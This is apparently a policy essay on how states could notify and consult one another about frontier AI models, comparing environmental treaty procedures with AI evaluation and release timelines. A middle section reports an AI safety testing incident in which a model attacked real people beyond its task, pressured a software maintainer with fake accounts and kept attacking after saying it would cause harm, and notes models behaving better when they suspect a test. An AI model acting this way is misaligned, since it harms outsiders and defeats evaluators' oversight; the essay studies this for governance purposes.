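The proposed institution would call meetings about a particular level of ability, which is not the main job of any of the other bodies. The Call does not specify who would tell the institution that a model has crossed the threshold. A duty to notify would fill that gap. If tests of the example model could not rule out serious help with making a pathogen, the state of origin would inform the institution, which would summon the other states for talks. Because the trigger would be a measured ability, these talks would normally come after most of the training. The Call does not require a company to hold back the model while governments meet.

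The Call does not require anything. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, quotes the law professor Malcolm Langford, who points out that there is no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions. He describes the Call as a promise to want to make rules. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, adds that the leaders' signatures do not control what an American company develops. That seems right about notice before training, since the state where most frontier models originate has not signed. The Call may matter more for incident alerts. Australia, which has signed, waited three months to hear about a breach and so has reason to press for shared reporting.

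Some of the signatories went a little further in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Publication reaches every state at once, so no government has to decide whom to notify. It also allows American developers to inform other countries even though their own government has promised nothing. However, the declaration does not require participants to announce training runs, and they decide for themselves which findings are sensitive.

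### A small network of testing institutes

Of the four candidates, only the testing institutes already have staff who could read a technical notice about a frontier model and act on it the same week. They have secure ways of working with developers, and some have tested models together. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, grew out of a 2024 agreement between ten countries and the EU, according to Belfield's list. With so few members, the network could agree on secrecy rules quickly.

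Governments outside the network can make arrangements with individual members. Norway was not on Belfield's list, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a plan, signed on 12 November, for closer cooperation between the British institute and AI Norway, including "exchanging knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems". The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the two ministers committed only to explore this and the other areas of cooperation. If Britain learned something alarming about the example model, it could therefore decide whether and when to tell Norway.

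Members of the network are not guaranteed to be notified either. Australia was one of the ten countries, but its government did not hear about Medicare until September. The network exists to improve testing and has no mandate to pass on information about incidents. Adding that mandate would be simple, but it would be harder to justify notifying only ten or twenty governments of a danger to everyone while the other 170 or so learn about it from the news.

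### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models provide some evidence of how governments react to selective treatment. Epoch AI described in June how the company had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and had given it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Foreign governments could read about the model, but a government with neither access nor a partner with access could not find out which weaknesses it would expose in the country's banks or power companies.

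Anthropic released the successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, and the US government soon directed it to block foreign nationals from using them. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were unavailable to everyone for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls. It also reported that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier systems with few rules and little transparency.

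Foreign reactions came within days. At their summit on 15 to 17 June, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026), the European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty and complained that Europe relies on American providers "and hopes it will be fine". In August, Uppsala University (2026) described a memo that warns mid-sized economies about the "selective withholding of frontier capabilities" and suggests they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build frontier models.

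At least one foreign government soon gained access. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, according to its October report. The UK has a large testing institute and long-standing agreements with American developers, which most countries lack.

These disputes were mainly about access, and a right to notification would not have settled them, because a state can know what a model does and still not be allowed to use it. Even so, a scheme that told only a favoured group about new dangers could give the excluded countries another reason to build frontier models of their own. If export controls can stop a foreigner from using a model, they might also stop an American official or company from sending technical details about it abroad, so a treaty should require the state of origin to exempt its notices from those controls.

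### Leaks and unread notices

One reason not to notify every state is that the notice could leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a notice, independently of the others. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 192 recipients, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁹², or about 85%. The 1% is invented, and some governments would pass secrets on deliberately, but at any plausible rate the state of origin has to assume that anything it sends to all states will become public.

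It hardly matters who receives a short notice before training. Competitors might like to know the size and date of a run, but they can often guess. The choice of recipient matters more for a fuller notice, which could describe how testers got the model to design a pathogen, or help a hostile intelligence service identify which company's weights are worth stealing. An early incident alert may reveal a security hole that nobody has closed yet.

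The other objection is that many governments could not do much with the information. Most have no testing institute, and an official who receives a page of benchmark scores may have nobody to ask what they mean. These governments should still receive the notice, but it should come with an explanation. A government can tell its hospitals to install security updates by a certain date without understanding reinforcement learning. The Call asks for every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation, and the Paris declaration gives the testing network a role in making results accessible to more countries. An agency could employ people to write each explanation once for all governments.

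Different documents could therefore go to different recipients:

| Document | First recipient | Who else could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice before training | All states, through a public register | Anyone |
| Fuller notice after worrying tests | An agency or, until there is one, the testing institutes | States that accept the secrecy rules; a public summary for the rest |
| Incident alert | The states whose people or systems the model harmed | Other states that it may have reached, then the public once the hole is closed |

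The public summary is important because without it, only a small group of governments would know that a danger existed. It could be as brief as a statement that tests had failed to rule out a named danger in a named model. An excluded state could then use a right like the one in article 11 to ask for more information.

Negotiators would probably argue most about who can see the fuller notice. Requiring secure storage and a clean record on leaks would be fairer than requiring an alliance with the United States, and Kenya or Brazil could meet both conditions with some help. China could also store the notice securely, but the United States seems very unlikely to send it details of an American model's hacking ability on any terms.

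## What the assessment and the notification should contain

Customary international law gives little guidance on the contents of an impact assessment. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice left the contents to each state's own law, as long as the assessment suits the nature and size of the project and the harm it is likely to do. The International Law Commission added that an assessment should cover effects on people and property as well as on the environment. A treaty on AI would have to be more specific, because otherwise the state of origin would decide how much other states learn.

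### From power station to language model

An appendix to the Espoo Convention lists nine items for an environmental assessment. Each has a rough counterpart for the example model.

| Item in the Espoo list | Power station | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| The activity and its purpose | Site, fuel, output | Developer, planned computation, kinds of training data, intended uses |
| Reasonable alternatives, including no project | Another site or a cleaner fuel | A smaller model; leaving out data on dangerous viruses; a narrower release; no training |
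| The environment it may affect | Air, rivers and towns on both sides of the border | Users, languages and vulnerable computer systems abroad |
| Likely harm and how serious it is | Pollution by place and season | Cyberattacks, help with weapons, fraud, loss of control |
| Mitigation | Filters on the chimney | Training to refuse, filters on requests, protection of the weights |
| Methods, assumptions and data | A model of how smoke spreads | Tests, number of attempts, the testers' access |
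| Gaps in knowledge | Missing wind records | Untested abilities and languages |
| Monitoring | Sensors in both countries | Misuse reports; new tests after further training |
| Non-technical summary | A few pages for residents | A few pages for ministers and hospital managers |

The assessment has to set out alternatives before training, while a government can still ask why the developer needs such a large model or whether it could leave virology papers out of the training data. After training, the developer has spent the money, and the remaining alternatives mostly concern who gets access to the model.

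Harm abroad is the hardest item to fill in, because nobody can say in advance which countries the example model will harm. Under the Espoo Convention, the state of origin can ask the affected state for information about its environment. The equivalent for AI would be asking Kenya which of its hospitals run outdated software, and Kenya might not want to disclose that in writing. The assessment will probably have to describe types of target and let each government work out how many it has.

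Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want developers to document their safety work throughout development and disclose it to an independent auditor. They draw partly on aviation, where software makers must keep records that regulators can trace throughout a product's life. Japan's nuclear industry also had formal procedures for managing risk, but according to research they cite, its habit of overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" contributed to the Fukushima disaster. An AI developer could likewise fill in all nine items and still avoid the most worrying question. Kierans and colleagues therefore want companies to record which risks they accepted and why.

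### A safety case for cyber misuse

An environmental assessment has to describe the harm and the measures against it, but it does not have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, as a safety case does. A safety case makes a claim about safety, gives an argument for it with evidence for each step, and lists the conditions of use under which the claim holds. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

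Suppose the developer wants to offer the example model online and claims that the service will not enable a person without hacking skills to shut down a hospital's network. The developer argues that the model can't carry out such an attack even with its safeguards off, and that filters will block most requests for help with parts of one. The evidence could include a government test like the one in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which used hacking puzzles and simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models on the simulated attacks. A developer whose model did equally well might have to stop arguing that the model can't carry out the attack and rely on the filters instead.

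The figures in this table are invented.

| Part of the safety case | Example model | What a foreign government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The online service won't enable an unskilled person to shut down a hospital network | Whether the claim covers what it fears, such as attacks by skilled criminals |
| Argument | The model can't do it alone, and filters block requests for help | Whether the conclusion follows |
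| Evidence on ability | No successes in 40 attempts on a simulated hospital network, with filters off | Whether 40 attempts are enough; repeating them would take special access |
| Evidence on filters | The filters blocked 98% of 5,000 harmful requests in English | After release, how the filters handle its own languages |
| Conditions of use | The weights stay on the developer's servers; new tests follow any further training | Whether anyone has published the weights, but not whether the developer has retrained the model |

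A reader without access to the model can still calculate how high its success rate could be, given the reported failures. If a model fails all *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. For 40 attempts, this is about 7%. A criminal with a 7% chance of success per attempt who tried 50 times would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.93⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once, so 40 failures are compatible with a dangerous model. With 3,000 failures, the highest compatible success rate would be about 0.1%, and the same criminal would have at most about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

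This calculation is possible only if the notice includes the number of attempts. It also assumes that the simulated network was no harder to attack than a real hospital's, and that the testers made a serious effort. A foreign reader would have to take both on trust, and would not see any tests the developer left out.

### Joint tests in many languages

The 98% in the table is for English, and Kenya's government would want the figure for Kiswahili. Government testing institutes have looked into this. After a pilot in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, published the results of two larger joint exercises in mid-2025. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part in both.

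*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier of the two. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes had translated more than 6,000 of the prompts. Both a third AI model and human speakers of each language marked the answers.

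The human markers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Each language came within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On jailbreaking, however, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category. An assessment with one overall figure for safeguards could therefore be badly wrong for Kenya even if it is about right for France.

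The AI judge was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The disagreements most often arose when the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model recommended legal advice but also explained that the hair needed its root. The AI judge accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it.

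Some of the disagreement comes from differences in national law. The Canadian team, which marked the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no use as a copyright test because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

### Testing agents

The next exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of tests. In the first, two models were given simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. One model handled an average of about 46% of the tasks safely and the other about 23%, although some of the failures were technical. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human markers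 on 15 to 36% of tasks and another on 23 to 41%, even more often than in the previous exercise.

The second set tested hacking ability. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 puzzles from two collections, normally with ten attempts at each. They then varied settings such as the randomness of the output, the tools and the amount of text a model could process. Most of these changes made little difference to the results. The choice of collection mattered most, because one was much harder than the other.

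A single attempt at each of the 79 puzzles in the easier collection would have given a poor picture of what the models could do, because one model solved 39 of them on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 45. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40% of the puzzles that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

These exercises were not really designed to show that independent teams get the same results. In the language tests, Singapore produced nearly all the answers and the other teams marked them, although Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves in the earlier exercise, using a slightly different computing setup. Even with shared answers, the results differ slightly. For the same agent in English, the pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian chapter and 60% in the French chapter, a difference of four or five tasks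 out of 156. The report is also inconsistent about which of the two hacking models got worse with more random output. An official should therefore not read much into a three-point gap between two models.

Kenya's position is a warning for other recipients. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, calls the earlier exercise "extractive collaboration" and finds no record that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the tests. Both models were open-weight, so Kenya could still have downloaded them and run its own tests. It couldn't do that with the example model, because the developer keeps the weights.

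The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), as it is now called, has since issued best practices for automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. If a treaty adopted such practices, a notice could list any departures from them instead of describing every test in full.

### When test results mislead

The main objection to putting evaluation results in a notice is that they can mislead. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and the results also depend on how hard the testers tried and what access they had. The UK AI Security Institute's work on an incident in its own laboratory provides good evidence for all of this.

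On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a hacking test. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The model described the people it was targeting as simulated. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

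Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. They took Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet with all sixteen additions, it continued attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. A notice based only on its answers would have described a fairly cautious model. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

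Eight models were tested on 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so it might attack where that is easier. Opus 5.5's stated reason was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is more reassuring. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that. Astra's 32% may be too high. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included statements that its tool results were fake, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

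Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects it is in a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated while it was attacking a real person.

The notice should report tests of ability separately from tests of behaviour, because readers should interpret them differently. If a model fails an easy test of ability, that is reassuring as long as the testers tried hard to get it to succeed. Good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour, since the model may have behaved well only because it detected the test. The notice should therefore also report how often the model identified a situation as a possible test.

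The institute's access made a great difference to the investigation. It could read each model's full reasoning and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. It exchanged findings with Anthropic and gave METR the transcripts for an independent review. A Kenyan tester with an ordinary customer account could have done very little of this. Järviniemi and colleagues say that the models' written reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident, although they had no clear way to verify it.

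These are strong reasons not to treat a good test result as proof that a model is safe, but they do much less to justify leaving results out of a notice, since other states would then have to rely on the developer's assurances.

### The Paris Declaration

Some governments and companies have already promised to publish results in a standard format. They signed the Paris Declaration at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, committing to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. The commitment includes the standard format and a public repository for non-sensitive findings. According to the version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the repository could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

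Developers also commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. Their promise to support independent evaluators applies only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can argue that it doesn't have to give anyone more access than it does now.

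A standard format would make missing information easier for a foreign reader to spot. But the Declaration does not set a deadline for publication or list the tests that developers must run. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Declaration lacks enforcement power, and that there are no shared limits on risk.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six governments that the Prime Minister of Canada listed, probably because the Declaration stayed open for signature. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, but only the Canadian one includes Sakana AI. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc notes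 that China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Even the Declaration's wording varies between versions. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text omits it. A diplomat who wants to cite the Declaration in support of inspections should check which version the other side has.

### The Council of Europe's convention

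There is also a treaty that includes a duty to assess AI risks, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems. These measures must consider the severity and likelihood of the effects, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of the people affected, and require tests before first use and after significant changes. These requirements cover much of the Espoo list, though the convention addresses human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than harm across borders.

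The convention has limited reach for a model like the one in the example. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption probably covers the training of the example model. It is unclear whether a model becomes "available for use" when the developer's own staff start working with it.

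The convention does not require a party to send its assessments to other states. Under article 25, parties exchange useful information "as appropriate" about significant effects of AI, including risks that arise in research. A government could rely on this article to warn others about a model in training, but it could probably also choose to say nothing.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025, more than a dozen had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but none had ratified. China has not signed. The Council's treaty office publishes the current count. The convention will bind only those that ratify it, and the current US administration seems unlikely to do so.

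### A table of contents for the notice

One outline can combine the Espoo list, the safety case and the lessons from testing. The state of origin would fill in the middle column before training, and the right-hand column if later tests could not rule out a listed danger.

| Part | Short notice before training | Fuller notice after tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contacts | Developer, responsible agency, and an official who answers questions | Any changes |
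| 2. The model | Planned computation and dates, kinds of data, intended uses | Actual computation, later training, who will get access and when |
| 3. Alternatives | Reasons for this size and this data | Options for a narrower or later release |
| 4. Harm abroad | Dangers that the developer will test for | Findings on each danger, likely targets, results by language |
| 5. Safeguards | Protection of the weights during training | A safety case for each danger, with its conditions of use |
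| 6. Evidence | Planned tests and who will run them | All results, with attempts, tools, budgets, the testers' access and who marked the answers |
| 7. Uncertainty | Forecast of the model's abilities, and how accurate earlier forecasts were | Untested abilities and languages; how often the model suspected a test |
| 8. Monitoring | How the developer will detect theft or an escape | Which changes or incidents will lead to new tests and a new notice |
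| 9. Decision | What the government has to decide, and the deadline for comments | The same, with any measures it is considering |
| 10. Summary | One page for non-specialists | The same, with practical steps such as security updates |

For the example model, the short notice might be two or three pages long. It would give the planned 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the 52 days of training, and most of the rest would come from the developer's existing plans. The fuller notice would be much longer. The state might withhold some details from it for security reasons, but should mark each omission where it occurs.

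Part 6 of the short notice, the list of planned tests, is probably its most valuable entry. If the developer has to submit this list before it knows the results, other states can compare it with the fuller notice and ask about anything missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. An early list also gives other governments time to request their own tests. Kenya, for example, could send the developer prompts in Kiswahili and fraud tasks based on the mobile payment services that Kenyans use.

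## Fitting consultation to the pace of model releases

Kenya's test prompts would be useful only if they arrived before the developer finished testing. Existing law gives states much more time to reply to a notice than developers usually take between models.

The standstill under the 2001 articles lasts up to six months. The International Law Commission explains in its official commentary, included in *International liability for injurious consequences* (2001), that this should be long enough for the affected state to evaluate the data and reach its own conclusion.

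The UN Watercourses Convention, which covers shared rivers and lakes, allows even longer. Article 13 gives a notified state six months to evaluate a planned project, and the state can ask for another six if the evaluation is especially difficult. Article 14 bars the project from going ahead during this time without the notified state's consent. If that state then objects that the project would breach the treaty's main rules, Article 17 lets it request a further six-month pause for talks. The total delay can therefore reach 18 months, but the notified state can't veto the project permanently.

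The Espoo Convention sets no fixed period for replying to a notification. The state of origin names a reasonable time, "taking into account the nature of the proposed activity", which could mean two weeks for a language model. For big construction projects, the whole procedure can take years. The countries along the route of Nord Stream, a pair of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea, notified their neighbours in November 2006, and the final environmental report was not ready until March 2009.

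| Process | Duration |
|---|---|
| Reply under the Commission's articles | Up to 6 months |
| Reply and talks under the Watercourses Convention | 6 to 18 months |
| Nord Stream, from notice to final report | 28 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) to Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | About 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 5 months, with Fable 5.1 in between |
| Pre-training the example model | 52 days |

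### A reply due in December

Suppose the United States had notified other countries of Fable 5 on the day Anthropic launched it, and had given them six months, until 9 December 2026, to reply. Anthropic released the model's second successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a government that used the full six months would be commenting on a model that was already two versions out of date.

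The notice itself would have gone out of date even faster. On 12 June, three days after launch, a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with different safeguards) offline, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. A description of the safeguards written on 9 June would therefore have been wrong by 1 July, when Fable 5 came back.

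If the six months had also been a standstill, Fable 5 would still have been on hold when Fable 5.2 was ready. A separate notice for Fable 5.2 on 9 November would then have delayed that model until May 2027.

The American government would also need legal authority to impose the wait, since American law doesn't require a permit to release a model. In June the government used export controls instead.

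### What there is to talk about

Even without a veto, an affected state can ask for changes to how the developer releases the model. The Commission wanted these consultations to be more than "a mere formality". The states must weigh, among other factors, whether there are ways to prevent or reduce the harm. For AI, these would mostly be extra safeguards, staged access, and time for defenders to fix their systems.

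The talks over Fable 5's safeguards began with a jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, known software flaws. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Even so, the two sides agreed on new safeguards in 18 days. The US government was negotiating with a domestic company whose product it had already switched off. Kenya would have much less leverage, but it could bring its own evidence, such as a jailbreak that works in Kiswahili.

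Under staged access, a small group gets the model before everyone else. In June, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An affected state could ask for its central bank or main hospital network to be included in such a group.

It could also ask for time. If a model is good at finding security holes, software maintainers need time to fix those holes before criminals get the same help.

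### Two months for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best example so far of a developer trying to create that time. In April, Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations including twelve major technology partners and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They used it to find flaws in their own and open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards against its use for hacking.

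The defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in its first month. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed fixes for only 97, or about 6%. After five months, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, and only about a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer.

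These counts probably understate the benefit, because some maintainers may fix a flaw without reporting back, and because the most dangerous flaws matter more than the total. Companies can also fix their own code much faster. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that business customers used a separate Anthropic product to fix 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. According to the same article, some open-source developers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

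The security expert Bruce Schneier is more critical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He complains that almost none of the flaws have been patched and that Anthropic won't release the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, holding back Mythos gave defenders less time than it seemed to, since attackers could have used other models.

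Two months is also short by the software industry's own standards. Anthropic describes a convention of publishing a vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. Anthropic also expected that defending the world's software "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months. A consultation could reasonably aim for fixes to the worst flaws in the most important systems, since no government could hold back a model until everything was fixed. It should settle who will pay for the work as well as how long it will take, because another month will not much help a hospital that has nobody to install updates.

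### Five ways to save time

The state of origin could send its notice at the start of training. Other states would then have until the end of testing to reply, and the developer would lose no time. But the notice could contain only plans and forecasts, because nobody would know much about the model yet. Early notice therefore works better for questions about the project, such as whether to train on virology papers, than for questions about a jailbreak.

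Another option is a standing assessment of a developer's whole programme, with a short update for each model. The full assessment would describe how the company tests its models, protects the weights and handles incidents, most of which changes little between versions. For Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the United States would have sent a few pages on what was new. Environmental law provides some basis for this. Espoo's protocol on strategic environmental assessment requires assessments of certain government plans and programmes, though not of a private company's plans. The 2001 articles also require a permit for major changes, and the Commission's examples include large-scale use of new technology and any increase that takes the activity over a threshold.

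A standing assessment risks making updates routine. A developer that has sent six unremarkable updates might describe a seventh model in the same words, even if its hacking ability has doubled. Every update should therefore include the new test results, and a materially worse result should require a full notice. States would also need to redo the main assessment regularly, perhaps once a year.

A treaty could also cut the reply period to days or weeks, and let the state of origin treat silence as no objection. Similarly, under article 16 of the *1997 Watercourses Convention*, a state that has received no objection within six months may go ahead with the project as notified, although it must still use the river fairly and avoid significant harm.

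Short reply periods reduce the number of notices a government has open at once. If ten developers each gave four notices a year, a ministry would receive 40. It would have about 20 open at any time if it had six months to reply to each, but only one or two if it had 14 days. It would still have the same amount to read, however, and a government with no testing institute might miss every deadline simply because it had nobody to read the notices. It would be fairer to let such a state ask for more time, as the Watercourses Convention does, and to have an agency or a group of testing institutes advise it.

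A standstill could be limited to models that cross a danger threshold. The United States already has part of such a system. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

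NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents this test as the foundation a workable mandatory system would need. With the test, most models would face no delay. But the order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might pass. And because the test is classified, Kenya couldn't check whether a model should have triggered a standstill. A treaty could state the threshold in general terms, such as the ability to attack a simulated company network without help, while the test stays secret.

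The last option is to review the model after release. The Commission's articles allow consultations while an activity is under way, and the Fable 5 case shows that a government can get safeguards changed at that stage. But customers everywhere lost access for more than two weeks in the process, and in a worse case, criminals could have used the weakness before anyone noticed it. Review after release also works only if the developer can change or withdraw the model. It is still worth having alongside the other options, because millions of users will find problems that testers missed.

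None of these measures is enough alone, but they combine fairly easily. The standing assessment and early notice would cover every model above the compute threshold, while the standstill and short reply period would apply only to the few with worrying test results.

### If careless competitors don't wait

Many people in government and industry think any delay helps less careful competitors. Trump postponed the May draft of his order, and TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) reports that he worried it could "get in the way" of competing with China. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company, warned that recent limits on American models could slow innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory.

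The safety argument against a 30-day wait is more serious than the commercial one. Suppose a careful developer waits 30 days and a careless one doesn't. During that month, the best model available may be the one with the weakest safeguards. Criminals can use it while hospitals and banks wait for the better model that could help them defend themselves. The careless developer also gains customers and money for its next model. If this happens with every release, the rule could gradually increase the market share of the companies it was meant to restrain.

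The pace of model releases is a strong argument against a six-month standstill. Six months is longer than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, so a developer that waited could fall more than a full version behind a competitor that didn't.

The argument is much weaker against a short wait for a few models, because a fixed delay doesn't accumulate across releases. If a developer finishes a model every 150 days and always waits 30 days, it releases models on days 30, 180 and 330, still 150 days apart, so its competitor gains 30 days only once. The developer can also give defenders early access during the wait, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, so that defenders don't have to rely on the weaker model.

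But this calculation assumes that work on the next model continues during the wait. If the developer's staff use each new model to help build the next one, a ban on internal use would delay the next model too, and the delays would add up. For a danger such as hacking by customers, the standstill should therefore cover only external release. If the tests suggest that the model might escape or sabotage its developer's work, internal use is itself dangerous, and the extra delay is probably worth accepting.

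American developers already seem to face a wait at home too. The administration completed its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of American politics, had made much the same complaint about the June order. If the government is going to examine a model for up to 30 days anyway, other states could study a notice during that time without adding any delay.

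Secrecy may be the obstacle. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a notice could still describe the test results, but foreign testers couldn't check them.

A law that binds every developer in the state of origin would prevent a careless company there from gaining an advantage by refusing to wait. Preventing a company in a rival state from doing the same would require an agreement between the two states.

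### A timetable for the example model

The dates below are invented, apart from the 52 days of pre-training. The developer wants to release the model online on 1 July 2027 and already has a standing assessment on file. The right-hand column assumes that the tests can't rule out that the model would give serious help with hacking.

| Date in 2027 | Tests rule out the listed dangers | Tests can't rule out serious help with hacking |
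|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Short notice on a public register; other states can send comments and test prompts | The same |
| 1 March | Pre-training starts | The same |
| 22 April | Pre-training ends; post-training and tests follow | The same |
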